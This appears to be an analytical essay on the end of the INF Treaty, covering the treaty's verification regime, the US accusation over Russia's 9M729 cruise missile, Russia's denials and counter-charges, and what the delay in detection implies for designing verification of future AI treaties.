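# The collapse of the INF Treaty over Russia's 9M729 missile and its lessons for AI treaties

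## What the INF Treaty banned and how compliance was checked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denies that the missile can fly far enough to be banned.

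Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. It eliminated a whole class of weapons and let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile bases for the first time. The later dispute centered on a few definitions in the text and on what inspectors were allowed to examine.

### Why the missiles alarmed Europe

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile (one that a rocket launches on an arc) with three nuclear warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a briefing for American legislators, puts its range at 4,000 km. From Soviet soil, it could hit most members of NATO, the Western alliance, but not the United States. NATO had no weapons in Western Europe that could strike Moscow in return.

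The fear was as much political as military. If the Soviet Union attacked Europe, an American president would have to decide whether to fire long-range missiles, knowing that Soviet missiles would then hit American cities. Europeans asked whether Washington would really "trade New York for Bonn". Gottemoeller (2007), in *LOOKING BACK*, describes the defence of Europe as a chain of threats running from weapons on the continent to the American arsenal. The SS-20 broke the middle of that chain, leaving NATO to choose between short-range weapons that could not reach Soviet territory and all-out nuclear war.

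NATO responded in December 1979 with the dual-track decision. Starting in 1983, it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly under power like aircraft, in five European countries. Meanwhile, the United States would try to negotiate limits. Large protests followed, the best known at the British air base of Greenham Common. In 1981 Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. By Gottemoeller's account, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who came up with the idea, did not expect Moscow ever to accept it. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than the zero option by also covering shorter-range missiles.

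### What the treaty prohibited

Article I of the INF Treaty required each side to eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles and "not have such systems thereafter" (Reagan Library, 1987). Article IV gave them three years to destroy the intermediate-range missiles (above 1,000 km and up to 5,500 km), and Article V gave them 18 months to destroy the shorter-range ones (500 to 1,000 km). Article VI banned both sides from producing or flight-testing either kind of missile and from producing launchers for them. Possession, production and flight-testing were separate violations, so a state could break the treaty without fielding a missile.

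The ban applied to missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. The treaty did not cover the warheads themselves, and a country could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before crushing, burning or blowing up the missile.

The bigger omission was missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. Both countries kept cruise missiles of these kinds with ranges comparable to those of the banned missiles. Gottemoeller argues that a total ban made the treaty easier to verify. For ballistic missiles this seems right, because nobody had to count missiles against a limit, and finding a single SS-20 would have proved a violation. The advantage was smaller for cruise missiles, because a legal naval missile and an illegal ground-launched one might be nearly identical.

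By the end of May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 654 Soviet SS-20s among them, along with 443 American ground-launched cruise missiles and only 80 Soviet ones. The Soviet cruise missiles were SSC-X-4s, which the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed. Cruise missiles were thus a small part of what American inspectors checked in the Soviet Union.

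### Telling a banned cruise missile from a legal one

Article II(2) defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Such a missile is a "ground-launched cruise missile" under the treaty if it is launched from the ground and delivers a weapon.

Article VII(4) defines range capability differently for new ballistic missiles and new cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range capability is the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it. A cruise missile's is the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the earth's surface from launch to impact. Suppose a state builds a missile with fuel for 2,000 km but only ever flies it 300 km. The treaty would allow it as a ballistic missile, because its range capability would be 300 km, but ban it as a cruise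 missile, because its range capability would be 2,000 km.

This is a sensible rule against cheating, since a cruise missile can land with its tank half full. But no single short test will show the missile's full range, so the other side has to estimate how much fuel it holds and how fast the engine burns it. The article also doesn't specify the speed or altitude of the "standard design mode", though both affect how far the missile can fly on its fuel.

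Other paragraphs of Article VII apply the ban to whole types. If one ground-launched cruise missile has a forbidden range, all ground-launched missiles of that type are treated as having one (VII(2)). If one launcher has held or fired such a missile, every launcher of the same type counts as a launcher for that missile (VII(8)).

Then comes the exception. Navies and air forces were free to develop long-range cruise missiles, and it is convenient to test these from land. Article VII(11) therefore says that a cruise missile does not count as ground-launched if four things are true:

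- it is "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode";
- the test takes place at a test site;
- the launcher is fixed to the ground and serves only for tests;
- the launcher is distinguishable from the launchers of ground-launched cruise missiles.

A satellite can, with luck, check the last three conditions. It can't check the first, which depends on the owner's intention, because a 2,000 km flight from a fixed stand looks the same whether the missile is meant for a frigate or a truck. If the owner later fires the same missile from a mobile launcher, even over a short distance, the exception no longer covers it. The American accusation would rest on this combination of tests.

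### How each side checked the other

Checking started from a memorandum attached to the treaty, which listed every missile, launcher and associated facility that the parties had on 1 November 1987. Under Article IX, they updated the lists when the treaty came into force and every six months afterwards, and reported each missile movement within 48 hours of its completion. They sent these updates and reports through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed communication offices in the two capitals. The State Department counts 133 declared facilities on the Soviet side and 31 on the American.

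Inspectors then checked the lists on site. *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Richter's detailed history of the inspections, describes a first round in July and August 1988 that covered the declared sites except missile factories and broadly confirmed the data. Other teams watched missiles being destroyed or visited closed bases to confirm that nothing remained.

The most demanding visits were the short-notice ones. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The visiting team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but named the site only after landing, between four and 24 hours later. The host then had one hour to stop any missile leaving the site and nine hours to bring the team there. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours on site, with the right to look into any building, container or vehicle large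 enough to hold a banned missile. Only the hosts could operate the cameras. The inspectors reported only facts, and, as Richter points out, governments judged compliance.

Each country stationed up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. Americans watched the gates of the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in the Udmurt republic of Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Votkinsk mattered because it had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile whose second stage differed in length from the SS-20's by only a few centimetres. The Americans installed an X-ray system to look inside railcars. In March 1989 the Soviet side refused to let three railcars go through it, saying the two countries had not yet agreed that the equipment was ready. The US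 Secretary of State complained to the Soviet foreign minister, experts flew to Votkinsk, and the two sides settled the dispute within about nine days.

The last layer was national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites and radar. Article XII barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors or hiding things from them, though ordinary shelters and camouflage within deployment areas stayed legal. For at most the first three years, either side could also ask the other to open the roofs at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles and leave the missiles in view, and the host had six hours to comply.

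Published counts of the inspections disagree. In a speech published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), the American ambassador Steven Steiner gave 540 by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successor states, a total of 851. The State Department's fact sheet, issued five days earlier, lists 851 by the United States and 540 by the other side. It appears to give the total as the American count by mistake. Richter's figures support Steiner's count, since the Americans had made just over 400 inspections by May 1991 and had about 125 short-notice visits left in their quota. Interfax's *RF, US MILITARY OBSERVERS HOLD LAST ROTATION UNDER INF TREATY* reports a Russian count of 770 and 440, which is hard to reconcile with the quotas.

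### What inspectors could not check

Article XI gave inspectors access only to sites on the declared lists and to former sites that had since closed, and the Inspection Protocol confined them to the sites' specified boundaries. Inspectors had no right to visit an undeclared base, even if American intelligence saw something suspicious there. Richter's description of the short-notice inspections as "anytime, anywhere" is therefore too generous.

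Article XI also excluded missile factories from both the first round of inspections and the short-notice visits. Richter records an American visit in July 1988 to the Kalinin plant in Sverdlovsk, which had made the SSC-X-4, to confirm that production had ceased. But neither side had the right to enter a working missile plant, and even at Votkinsk the Americans stayed outside the fence. Article VII(12) also exempted the research and development launch sites used for booster rockets.

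The gate monitoring covered only ballistic missiles, and no factory had gate monitoring designed to detect cruise missiles. Under the Inspection Protocol, a vehicle too small or too light to carry an intermediate-range ballistic missile, or its longest stage, could leave Votkinsk without further inspection. Cruise missiles are much smaller and lighter, so under these rules a truck could have carried one past the inspectors.

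Missiles for ships and aircraft were outside the inspections. If inspectors at a declared site found a launch canister that the host said held a ground-launched missile of a type the treaty did not cover, they could look at the outside, measure it and use a radiation detector, but they could not open it. These limits would have applied to a missile whose owner put its range at 480 km.

Even when a missile was plainly subject to the treaty, inspectors only looked at its exterior and measured its dimensions. They never measured how far it could fly. They did their job of counting known types of objects at known places well, but the inspections were not designed to determine the disputed range of a new cruise missile.

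### Expiry, disputes and withdrawal

The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, after 13 years, although Article XV(1) gave the treaty unlimited duration. The drafters had tied inspections mainly to the destruction of an existing stock, and after 1991 the short-notice visits served only to confirm that old sites stayed closed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, Americans continued to monitor Votkinsk under START I, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. The two sides then had only satellites and other national intelligence to check compliance with the INF Treaty itself. Richter writes that early official assessments in Washington had been confident that these would be enough. The United States made its accusation public in 2014, 13 years after the inspections ended.

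Article XIII set up the Special Verification Commission, where the parties had to meet if either of them asked, to resolve questions about compliance and agree on measures that would make the treaty work better. The State Department counts 26 meetings in Geneva up to 2001, many on practical matters such as inspection procedures. The article provides for no vote, outside judge or penalty, so the commission could settle only what the parties were willing to settle. After inspections ended in 2001, any party could still call a meeting, but the commission could not send anyone to look at a missile unless its owner agreed.

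A party that no longer expected the commission to resolve a dispute could withdraw from the treaty. Article XV(2) required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that the party judged to have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019.

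## The American charge and the Russian denial

American officials first asked Russia about a suspect cruise missile in May 2013. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, and Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin proposing talks. The announcement did not name the missile or describe the evidence. The two sides met that September, and then in the Special Verification Commission in November 2016 and December 2017, but made no progress. According to an op-ed arguing the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), American officials raised the issue with Russian officials more than thirty times, and technical experts met six times.

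Meanwhile, Russia was deploying the missile. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that deployment began in December 2016, and General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American officer, confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017. Washington published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in November 2017.

### One missile, two kinds of test

The fullest public account of the charge is a November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Novator, a Russian design bureau, "probably" began developing the missile in secret in the mid-2000s, and that flight tests began late in that decade and were complete by 2015. The 9M729 flew well over 500 km from a fixed launcher in some tests and less than 500 km from a mobile launcher in others.

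A long flight from a fixed stand could be lawful under the treaty's exception for testing naval and air-launched missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that this exception was why American analysts had at first seen nothing wrong. They knew from 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but not that it was ground-launched. A short flight from a truck could also be lawful, since the treaty allowed ground-launched missiles that could not reach 500 km.

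If both flights used the same missile, the long flight proves that it has a forbidden range and the truck launch proves that it is ground-launched. The treaty therefore bans it, even though no truck-launched missile ever flew past 500 km. Russia also has no excuse for the long flights if it meant the missile for trucks all along.

The charge therefore depends on the word "same", and Coats offered no public evidence for it. He said that the 9M729 closely resembled other Novator missiles of the time, and that Russia probably expected tests of legal missiles at the same site to hide it. That is plausible, but the resemblance also makes it easier to mistake one missile for another, and the evidence that persuaded the agencies they had not done so is still secret. Earlier official wording was looser. Obama's officials spoke of a missile "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system"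 to banned ranges, which sounded like a long flight from a truck, though Coats claimed no such flight.

NATO gradually accepted the American view, as Topychkanov, Kile and Davis show in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*. In 2016 the alliance's leaders only called on Russia to keep the treaty viable. In July 2018 they called a violation "the most plausible assessment", and that December their foreign ministers strongly supported the American finding of a "material breach". The Dutch government had said a week earlier that it had independent confirmation of the violation. This is stronger evidence than NATO's statements, which might have rested on American intelligence alone.

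### The denial and the display

Russia's first defence was that Washington would not specify its accusation. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (January 2018) criticizes the Americans for blaming first the R-500, a cruise missile of the Iskander system also designated 9M728, then the naval Kalibr, and only then the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, it was outside experts who suspected the R-500, and Obama's officials said that it was the wrong missile. Either way, for more than three years the public heard the accusation without being given an official name for the missile.

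Russian officials can hardly have known so little. In October 2015 the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2015) quoted a Russian text in which an institute celebrated the end of state trials for the ground-based "9M728, 9M729", whose guidance it had built. By 2017 the United States said it had also given Russia the test coordinates, the manufacturers' names and the internal designation of the launcher's chassis.

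Russia acknowledged the missile's existence only after Washington had named it. According to some accounts, the Russian side was already discussing the 9M729 at the December 2017 commission meeting, but The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025) dates the first public acknowledgement to November 2018. That month Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, described it as an upgraded Iskander missile. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar test site on 18 September 2017 and that it flew less than 480 km. He also denied that Russia had ever developed or tested it for ranges of 500 km or more, which contradicts Coats.

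On 23 January 2019 the Russian foreign and defence ministries showed the missile's launcher and canister to reporters and foreign military attachés near Moscow. American and NATO officials stayed away, calling it a public relations event. The Russians said that the 9M729 was heavier than the 9M728, had a shorter range, and was 53 cm longer because it had a bigger warhead and a better guidance system. General Matveevsky, who commanded the army's missile and artillery forces, spoke of "increased transparency", according to *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS.

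The Russian account is not absurd as engineering, since a missile with a heavier warhead and the same fuel and engine will not fly as far. But visitors could not check the fuel. A canister shows the maximum length and width of the missile inside, but not the size of its tank, its weight or how fast its engine burns fuel, and that missile may differ from those in the field. A demonstration flight would not have settled the matter either, because the treaty also counted the distance a missile could have flown on its unused fuel.

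Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary for arms control, made the same objection after talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019. She said that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could travel, so Russia had to destroy it. This left Russia with very little to offer if it was telling the truth. Topychkanov and colleagues report that former officials and experts from both countries had suggested a proper inspection to work out the range. But by the end of 2018, Washington would accept only the missile's destruction.

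### Russia's counter-charges

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. The weakest charge concerned target missiles for missile-defence tests. One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 km. The United States replied that the treaty expressly allowed old booster stages in research, and that the targets had never carried weapons.

The second charge was that armed drones are ground-launched cruise missiles. This charge is stronger than it sounds, since an armed drone seems to fit the treaty's definition of such a missile, read literally. American officials answered that drones, unlike missiles, return after a mission, and that the treaty put no limits on "two-way, reusable" aircraft. This distinction is sensible and surely closer to what the negotiators had in mind, but the definition does not mention reuse.

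Russia's best argument concerned the Mk-41, a launcher the US Navy uses for both missile-defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a land-based version in Romania, at an Aegis Ashore site that began operating in May 2016, and planned another in Poland. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (October 2018), Russia feared that the Americans might secretly replace the interceptors with Tomahawks, turning a legal naval missile into a banned ground-launched one.

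The State Department replied that the land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk. It also argued that the treaty's ban on launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles did not cover this system, because nobody had launched such a missile from it. The Congressional Research Service accepts that reading but calls the definitions "somewhat circular". It adds that the treaty did not require the two versions to look different, and that it was unclear whether they would. The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* argues that modifying the system to fire cruise missiles would be simple.

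The launchers in Romania did not violate the treaty merely because they would be easy to modify. Most governments on both sides of the Atlantic and most independent experts thought that Russia had broken the treaty and found its counter-charge dubious, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). But Russia, like the United States, was worried about something it could not see from outside. At Geneva, Russia offered to demonstrate the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate the launchers in Romania. The Americans refused, saying that an inspection under Russian control would not give them the access they needed, according to Creighton (2019) in *The Breakdown of the INF*.

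Later events made the Russian worry seem more plausible. The US Army's Typhon, a ground-launched system introduced after the treaty ended, uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This does not show that the launchers in Romania could have fired them in 2016.

### How deliberate, and how serious?

Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, was among those who thought the charge was overstated. In The Moscow Times (2017), he questioned press accounts of the violation and suggested that Russia might see the matter differently. For some years he favored the explanation that Russia had tested a long-range naval missile, which it was allowed to have, from the wrong kind of launcher on land. That would have been a technical breach, which the two governments could have resolved.

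Some evidence supported this. In October 2014 the Russian press reported that a cruise missile had flown 2,600 km in a test the previous year, and a Defence Ministry source said it was a naval missile that Russia had fired from a platform on land to save money. A year later Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr missiles more than 1,500 km into Syria, which showed that Russia had a naval missile with the necessary range.

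American officials rejected the explanation. Two of them told Kristensen, a nuclear weapons researcher in Washington, that the violation was not a technical mistake, one or two slips in testing, or a naval missile fired from a ground launcher. Gottemoeller also said publicly that it was no technicality. As far as the public record shows, Russian officials never offered this innocent explanation in the talks, which counts more heavily against it. Russia instead denied that any long-range test of the 9M729 had taken place. According to Coats, it has refused to answer any questions about the fixed-launcher flights.

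The Moscow Times also quotes an expert who doubted that Russia could have kept such tests secret, since an intermediate-range flight would need the cooperation of a Central Asian state. This argument is stronger for ballistic missiles, which fly on a predictable path, than for cruise missiles, which can turn. The American account also requires that the flights looked legal, not that they were secret.

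Without the secret intelligence, nobody outside the two governments can say what flew from the fixed stand or what Russia intended it for. The missile's range is easier to estimate. Missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann did so for The Insider's *With neighbors like these* in August 2025, using dimensions that fit Russia's own statements (6.73 m long and 51.3 cm across). After allowing for the engine, warhead and structure, he found room for about 433 litres of fuel, or 407 kg. At 800 km/h the engine would burn about 188 kg an hour, so the missile could fly for a little over two hours and cover about 1,700 km.

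Hoffmann's inputs are rough, because he took the length of the 9M728 from a related naval missile and had to guess how the space inside was divided. But the errors would have to be very large for the Russian figure to be correct. At that burn rate, a range under 500 km implies less than 120 kg of fuel, under a third of what he thinks would fit.

Hoffmann's method also suggests that the shorter 9M728 broke the treaty, which he accepts is possible. By the same arithmetic, removing 53 cm of fuel from the longer missile shortens its range by only about 400 km, which would leave the 9M728 with a range of around 1,300 km. The United States never accused Russia over the 9M728, perhaps because nobody had seen it fly far. If so, the decisive American evidence against the 9M729 was its long flights rather than the size of its fuel tank.

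People who agreed that Russia had cheated still disagreed about how much it mattered. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he warned that ignoring it could erode other agreements. Selva thought that Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO. Both could be right. Russia already had ships and aircraft that could hit the same targets, but a truck-mounted launcher is cheaper and easier to hide.

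### The missile in Ukraine

In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country, the first confirmation of the missile's use in combat. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites other Ukrainian sources who said that Russia had launched the missile 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022, and that one flew over 1,200 km on 5 October. Two pieces of wreckage from an attack that day on Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv, bore the marking 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, studied pictures of the wreckage with other analysts and found the engine and other parts consistent with the 9M729.

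A second Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, followed in February 2026 with images of debris from four regions of western Ukraine. Lewis again identified the missile, and analysts at Janes, a British defence intelligence company, said he was highly likely to be right. Reuters could not verify where or when Ukrainian investigators had taken the photographs. Ukraine's General Prosecutor's Office publicly endorsed the 1,200 km figure, and a law enforcement source reported at least four more launches on 17 February.

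The identification is fairly solid. The flight distance comes from Ukrainian officials, who have not published the launch point, but the exact figure is not essential. Lapaiivka is more than 600 km from Russian territory, so any missile that reached it from Russia must have flown farther than the old limit allowed. Belarus is closer, but a launch from there would not match the distance the Ukrainians gave.

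Russia's defence ministry did not respond to either report. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, referred reporters to the military and, according to Dawn, said Russia had refuted the original American claims "very convincingly".

None of these flights broke the INF Treaty, which was no longer in force. They are evidence about the missile of 2017 only if its design had not changed by 2025, and Russia had been free to give it a larger fuel tank since August 2019. The United States extended the range of its own Precision Strike Missile, which had a design limit of 499 km and which the army tested beyond that distance in 2021. The published fragments do not settle whether the Russian design changed, because they carry a serial number and a designation but no reported date of manufacture.

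Even so, Russia's claim of 480 km is now very hard to believe. Hoffmann's estimate, which uses the missile's dimensions from 2019, before any later redesign, is more than three times the permitted range. A missile of the same name has since flown more than twice the limit, if the Ukrainian figure is right. Because the treaty banned the capability, a 9M729 that could fly 1,200 km in 2017 was illegal even if Russia never tested it that far. The case for a violation therefore no longer depends on Coats's account of the fixed launcher, which the flights over Ukraine cannot confirm.

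### Withdrawal, China and the moratorium

The Trump administration spent its first year reviewing the treaty and in December 2017 decided to stay in it. It also decided to sanction the missile's makers and begin research on an American equivalent, which the treaty allowed so long as nobody tested it. On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave, which surprised several allies. On 4 December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, a delay that European governments had asked for. Talks in Geneva failed in January. The United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. Putin suspended Russia's obligations the same day, promising a "symmetrical" response in remarks translated by MEMRI (2019).

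Trump cited China as well as Russia as a reason for withdrawing. China had never joined the treaty, and according to a report to Congress cited by Creighton, it had about 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, 95% of which would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had long wanted missiles of the banned type to use against China. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called China the "real reason" for the withdrawal.

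That probably goes too far, because Obama's officials had made the complaint about Russia five years earlier, while trying to save the treaty. But the violation does not explain the timing of the withdrawal, since the administration already knew about the deployed missiles when it decided to stay. China explains why Washington, after trying to reverse the breach, became willing to leave the treaty over it. It also helps explain the demand for total destruction, which a government keen to stay in might have softened.

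In 2007 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year Moscow and Washington invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice. If the American account is right, Russia instead chose to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it built the missile.

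Many who accepted that Russia had violated the treaty still thought the United States was wrong to leave it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* argues that a violation is no reason to throw away a law, and that withdrawal freed Russia to deploy more of the missiles. The objection is strong if outside pressure could still have changed Russia's mind. Five years of meetings had produced only Russia's admission that the missile existed, though Gottemoeller had argued in 2015 that exposure was holding back its deployment.

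After the treaty ended, Putin said Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020, Putin proposed inspections to show that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the Aegis Ashore launchers. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Washington was willing to discuss such measures until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

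Russia dropped the moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing the appearance of Typhon in the Philippines and Australia. By Ukraine's count, it began firing 9M729s regularly seventeen days later. Podvig took this sequence as a sign that the moratorium had had some effect, though the two launches in 2022, while it was still in force, partly conflict with that reading. By then Russia was also mass-producing the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that the treaty would have banned, and Belarus was preparing to host it.

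## Did verification fail, or did it work late?

The United States watched the missile's test flights and complained to Moscow in 2013, but Russia still deployed the missile at the end of 2016. If the American finding that Russia broke the treaty is right, verification may have broken down years earlier, or American monitoring may have worked, but slowly. Or perhaps the monitoring worked and the governments failed to use the warning. Choosing between these explanations depends on what verification was supposed to achieve.

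### The standard of 1988

American officials never promised to catch every violation. In January 1988 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators that no system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden some missiles (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). His test, quoted in *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), was whether the United States could "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit. He applied it only to militarily significant violations. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) notes that governments would still complain about lesser violations, but that this standard guided the design of verification.

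A treaty can fail Nitze's test even if the monitoring is excellent, because intelligence agencies can detect a violation in time but only governments can respond to it. The CIA's deputy director added in *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the ability to detect and respond would deter cheating, but it did not deter Russia.

### Would inspections have caught the missile?

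The inspections had ended in 2001, seven years before the tests began. Gottemoeller wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that without them "the treaty was vulnerable to violation". Nelson (2019) argues in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control* that the treaty lost value as it stopped supplying information, and that states are more likely to leave a treaty that provides little.

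*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements on the intensity of their verification. The INF Treaty came third, with 53.74 points out of 100, behind two later treaties on long-range weapons. But none of the score's six components measures how long inspection rights last, so the treaty gets full credit for its inspections even though it had none in its last 18 years.

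Even if inspections had continued under the old rules, inspectors could not have made short-notice visits to missile factories. With access to the test range, they would have found a fixed launcher of the kind the treaty allowed for naval missiles, and it would not have shown what the designers intended.

Inspectors would have had their best chance when Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, one unit stayed at the Kapustin Yar test site and another moved to a different base. If that base was on the old lists, inspectors could have measured a canister and perhaps noticed that the missile inside was longer than the 9M728. That would have embarrassed Russia, which was still refusing to admit that the new missile existed. But the measurement would not have revealed the missile's range, and it would have come more than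 two years after the public accusation.

Inspections would therefore have helped the United States more in proving its case than in finding the missile. They might also have discouraged Russia from starting, though nobody can test that. In 2008 American analysts could already see the missile flying. They needed to know whether it was meant for a ship, an aircraft or a truck, and the treaty's inspectors could not have told them.

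### Baker's case that monitoring was adequate

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls the timing of the American accusation "ambiguous" as evidence about the monitoring. He tentatively concludes that the monitoring was adequate, especially the national technical means. He thinks the United States probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage.

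Baker faults the monitoring because the United States took about five years to make an accusation. In its favor, he notes that Russia needed about two more years to finish testing, and that it may have been impossible to tell that the missile was a violation until late in the test program. He also cites American officials who said, five years after the first allegations, that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. That is less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty.

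The small number is his best evidence, though it comes from early in the deployment. By late 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described several battalions that threatened most of Europe. Even so, American officials did not think Russia had gained much. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told two House subcommittees that she was puzzled by Russia's interest in the missile, because its lawful weapons already covered the same targets. At the same hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *One Year Later* (2016), the Pentagon official Brian McKeon summarized a 2014 military assessment, which found that deployment would increase the risk to allies and pose an "indirect threat" to the United States.

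Baker also counts the INF Treaty's verification system among the strongest in nuclear arms control. He says the systems in this group have had no known major failure and have detected every known attempt at a serious violation. For the American-Russian treaties in the group, the record contains one alleged attempt at secret, serious cheating, the 9M729. It happened when no INF inspections were taking place, so it is evidence that satellites and analysts can detect cheating, but it is little evidence of how well inspectors can.

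His most interesting argument is that monitoring flight tests could be enough to detect a violation. Because the INF Treaty was a total ban, he reasons, a state that wanted to maintain or improve the banned missiles would have to fly them at banned ranges. Nitze had argued in 1988 that a hidden Soviet force would become steadily less reliable without flight tests.

The 9M729 case supports half of this argument. Russia did need long test flights, and the United States did see them. But the treaty banned only ground-launched missiles of that range, so a long flight by itself looked lawful. Flight-test monitoring would have been enough if the treaty had banned every cruise missile of that range, however launched. Because it did not, analysts also had to link the long flights to a truck-mounted launcher.

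### Counting the delay

Baker, citing Coats, measures his five years from the start of the missile's development. But Coats said the development probably dated to the mid-2000s, and he put the first tests in the late 2000s. The table uses 2005 for the start of development and 2008, the year Gottemoeller gave, for the first tests.

| Counting from | To first suspicion (end of 2011) | To private complaint (May 2013) | To public accusation (July 2014) |
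|---|---|---|---|
| Start of development (about 2005) | 6 to 7 years | about 8 years | about 9 years |
| First flight tests (2008) | 3 to 4 years | about 5 years | about 6 years |
| First suspicion (end of 2011) | | about 1½ years | about 2½ years |

Baker's figure of five years is sound, but he gives the wrong starting point for it. Five years fits the interval from the first tests to the private complaint. His "two more years" of testing also fits, since Coats said the tests were complete by 2015.

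The treaty banned possessing, producing and flight-testing the missiles, but not designing them, so there was no violation to detect until Russia produced or flight-tested one. Counting from the start of development is therefore the wrong way to judge American monitoring, and it makes that monitoring look much worse.

Counting from the first flight is fairer, but it still overstates the delay, because the evidence became incriminating only when the same missile flew from a mobile launcher. No official has published the date of that launch. Gottemoeller's account suggests that new evidence emerged in 2011. If that evidence was the first mobile launch, analysts may have needed only months to recognize the problem. If Russia had been firing from mobile launchers since 2008 or 2009, analysts missed the problem for two or three years.

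Some members of Congress did not believe Gottemoeller. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the 2015 hearing, read out a newspaper interview in which she seemed to say that a banned ground-launched missile had been flying since 2008. She answered that the paper had misquoted her, and that nobody had suspected a violation before the end of 2011. The date was politically awkward because the Senate had debated New START, another treaty with Russia, in 2010. If officials did suspect a violation earlier and kept quiet, the monitoring was better than Baker supposes, though the officials behaved worse.

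For Nitze's test, the time left before deployment matters more than any of these delays. Russia deployed the missile five years after the United States first suspected a violation, about three and a half years after the private complaint and almost two and a half years after the public accusation. NATO had taken only four years from its 1979 decision to deploy new missiles in Europe. The warning gave governments enough time to respond, provided they used it.

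### What the warning achieved

On 17 July 2014, shortly before the State Department announced its finding, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty: After Detection—What?* (House Armed Services Committee, 2015). The Obama administration never found a good response to the violation it had detected.

The Obama administration began with private talks. Gottemoeller raised the missile with Russian officials more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, and they never acknowledged that it existed. The administration was also slow to use the treaty's Special Verification Commission. In December 2015 Gottemoeller said that she would gladly convene it if she had "some inkling" that Russia would acknowledge the missile, though the treaty let either side call a meeting without any such sign. The administration asked for one in October 2016, when the press was reporting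 that Russia had built more missiles than it needed for tests. By the time the commission met again in December 2017, the missile had been deployed for a year.

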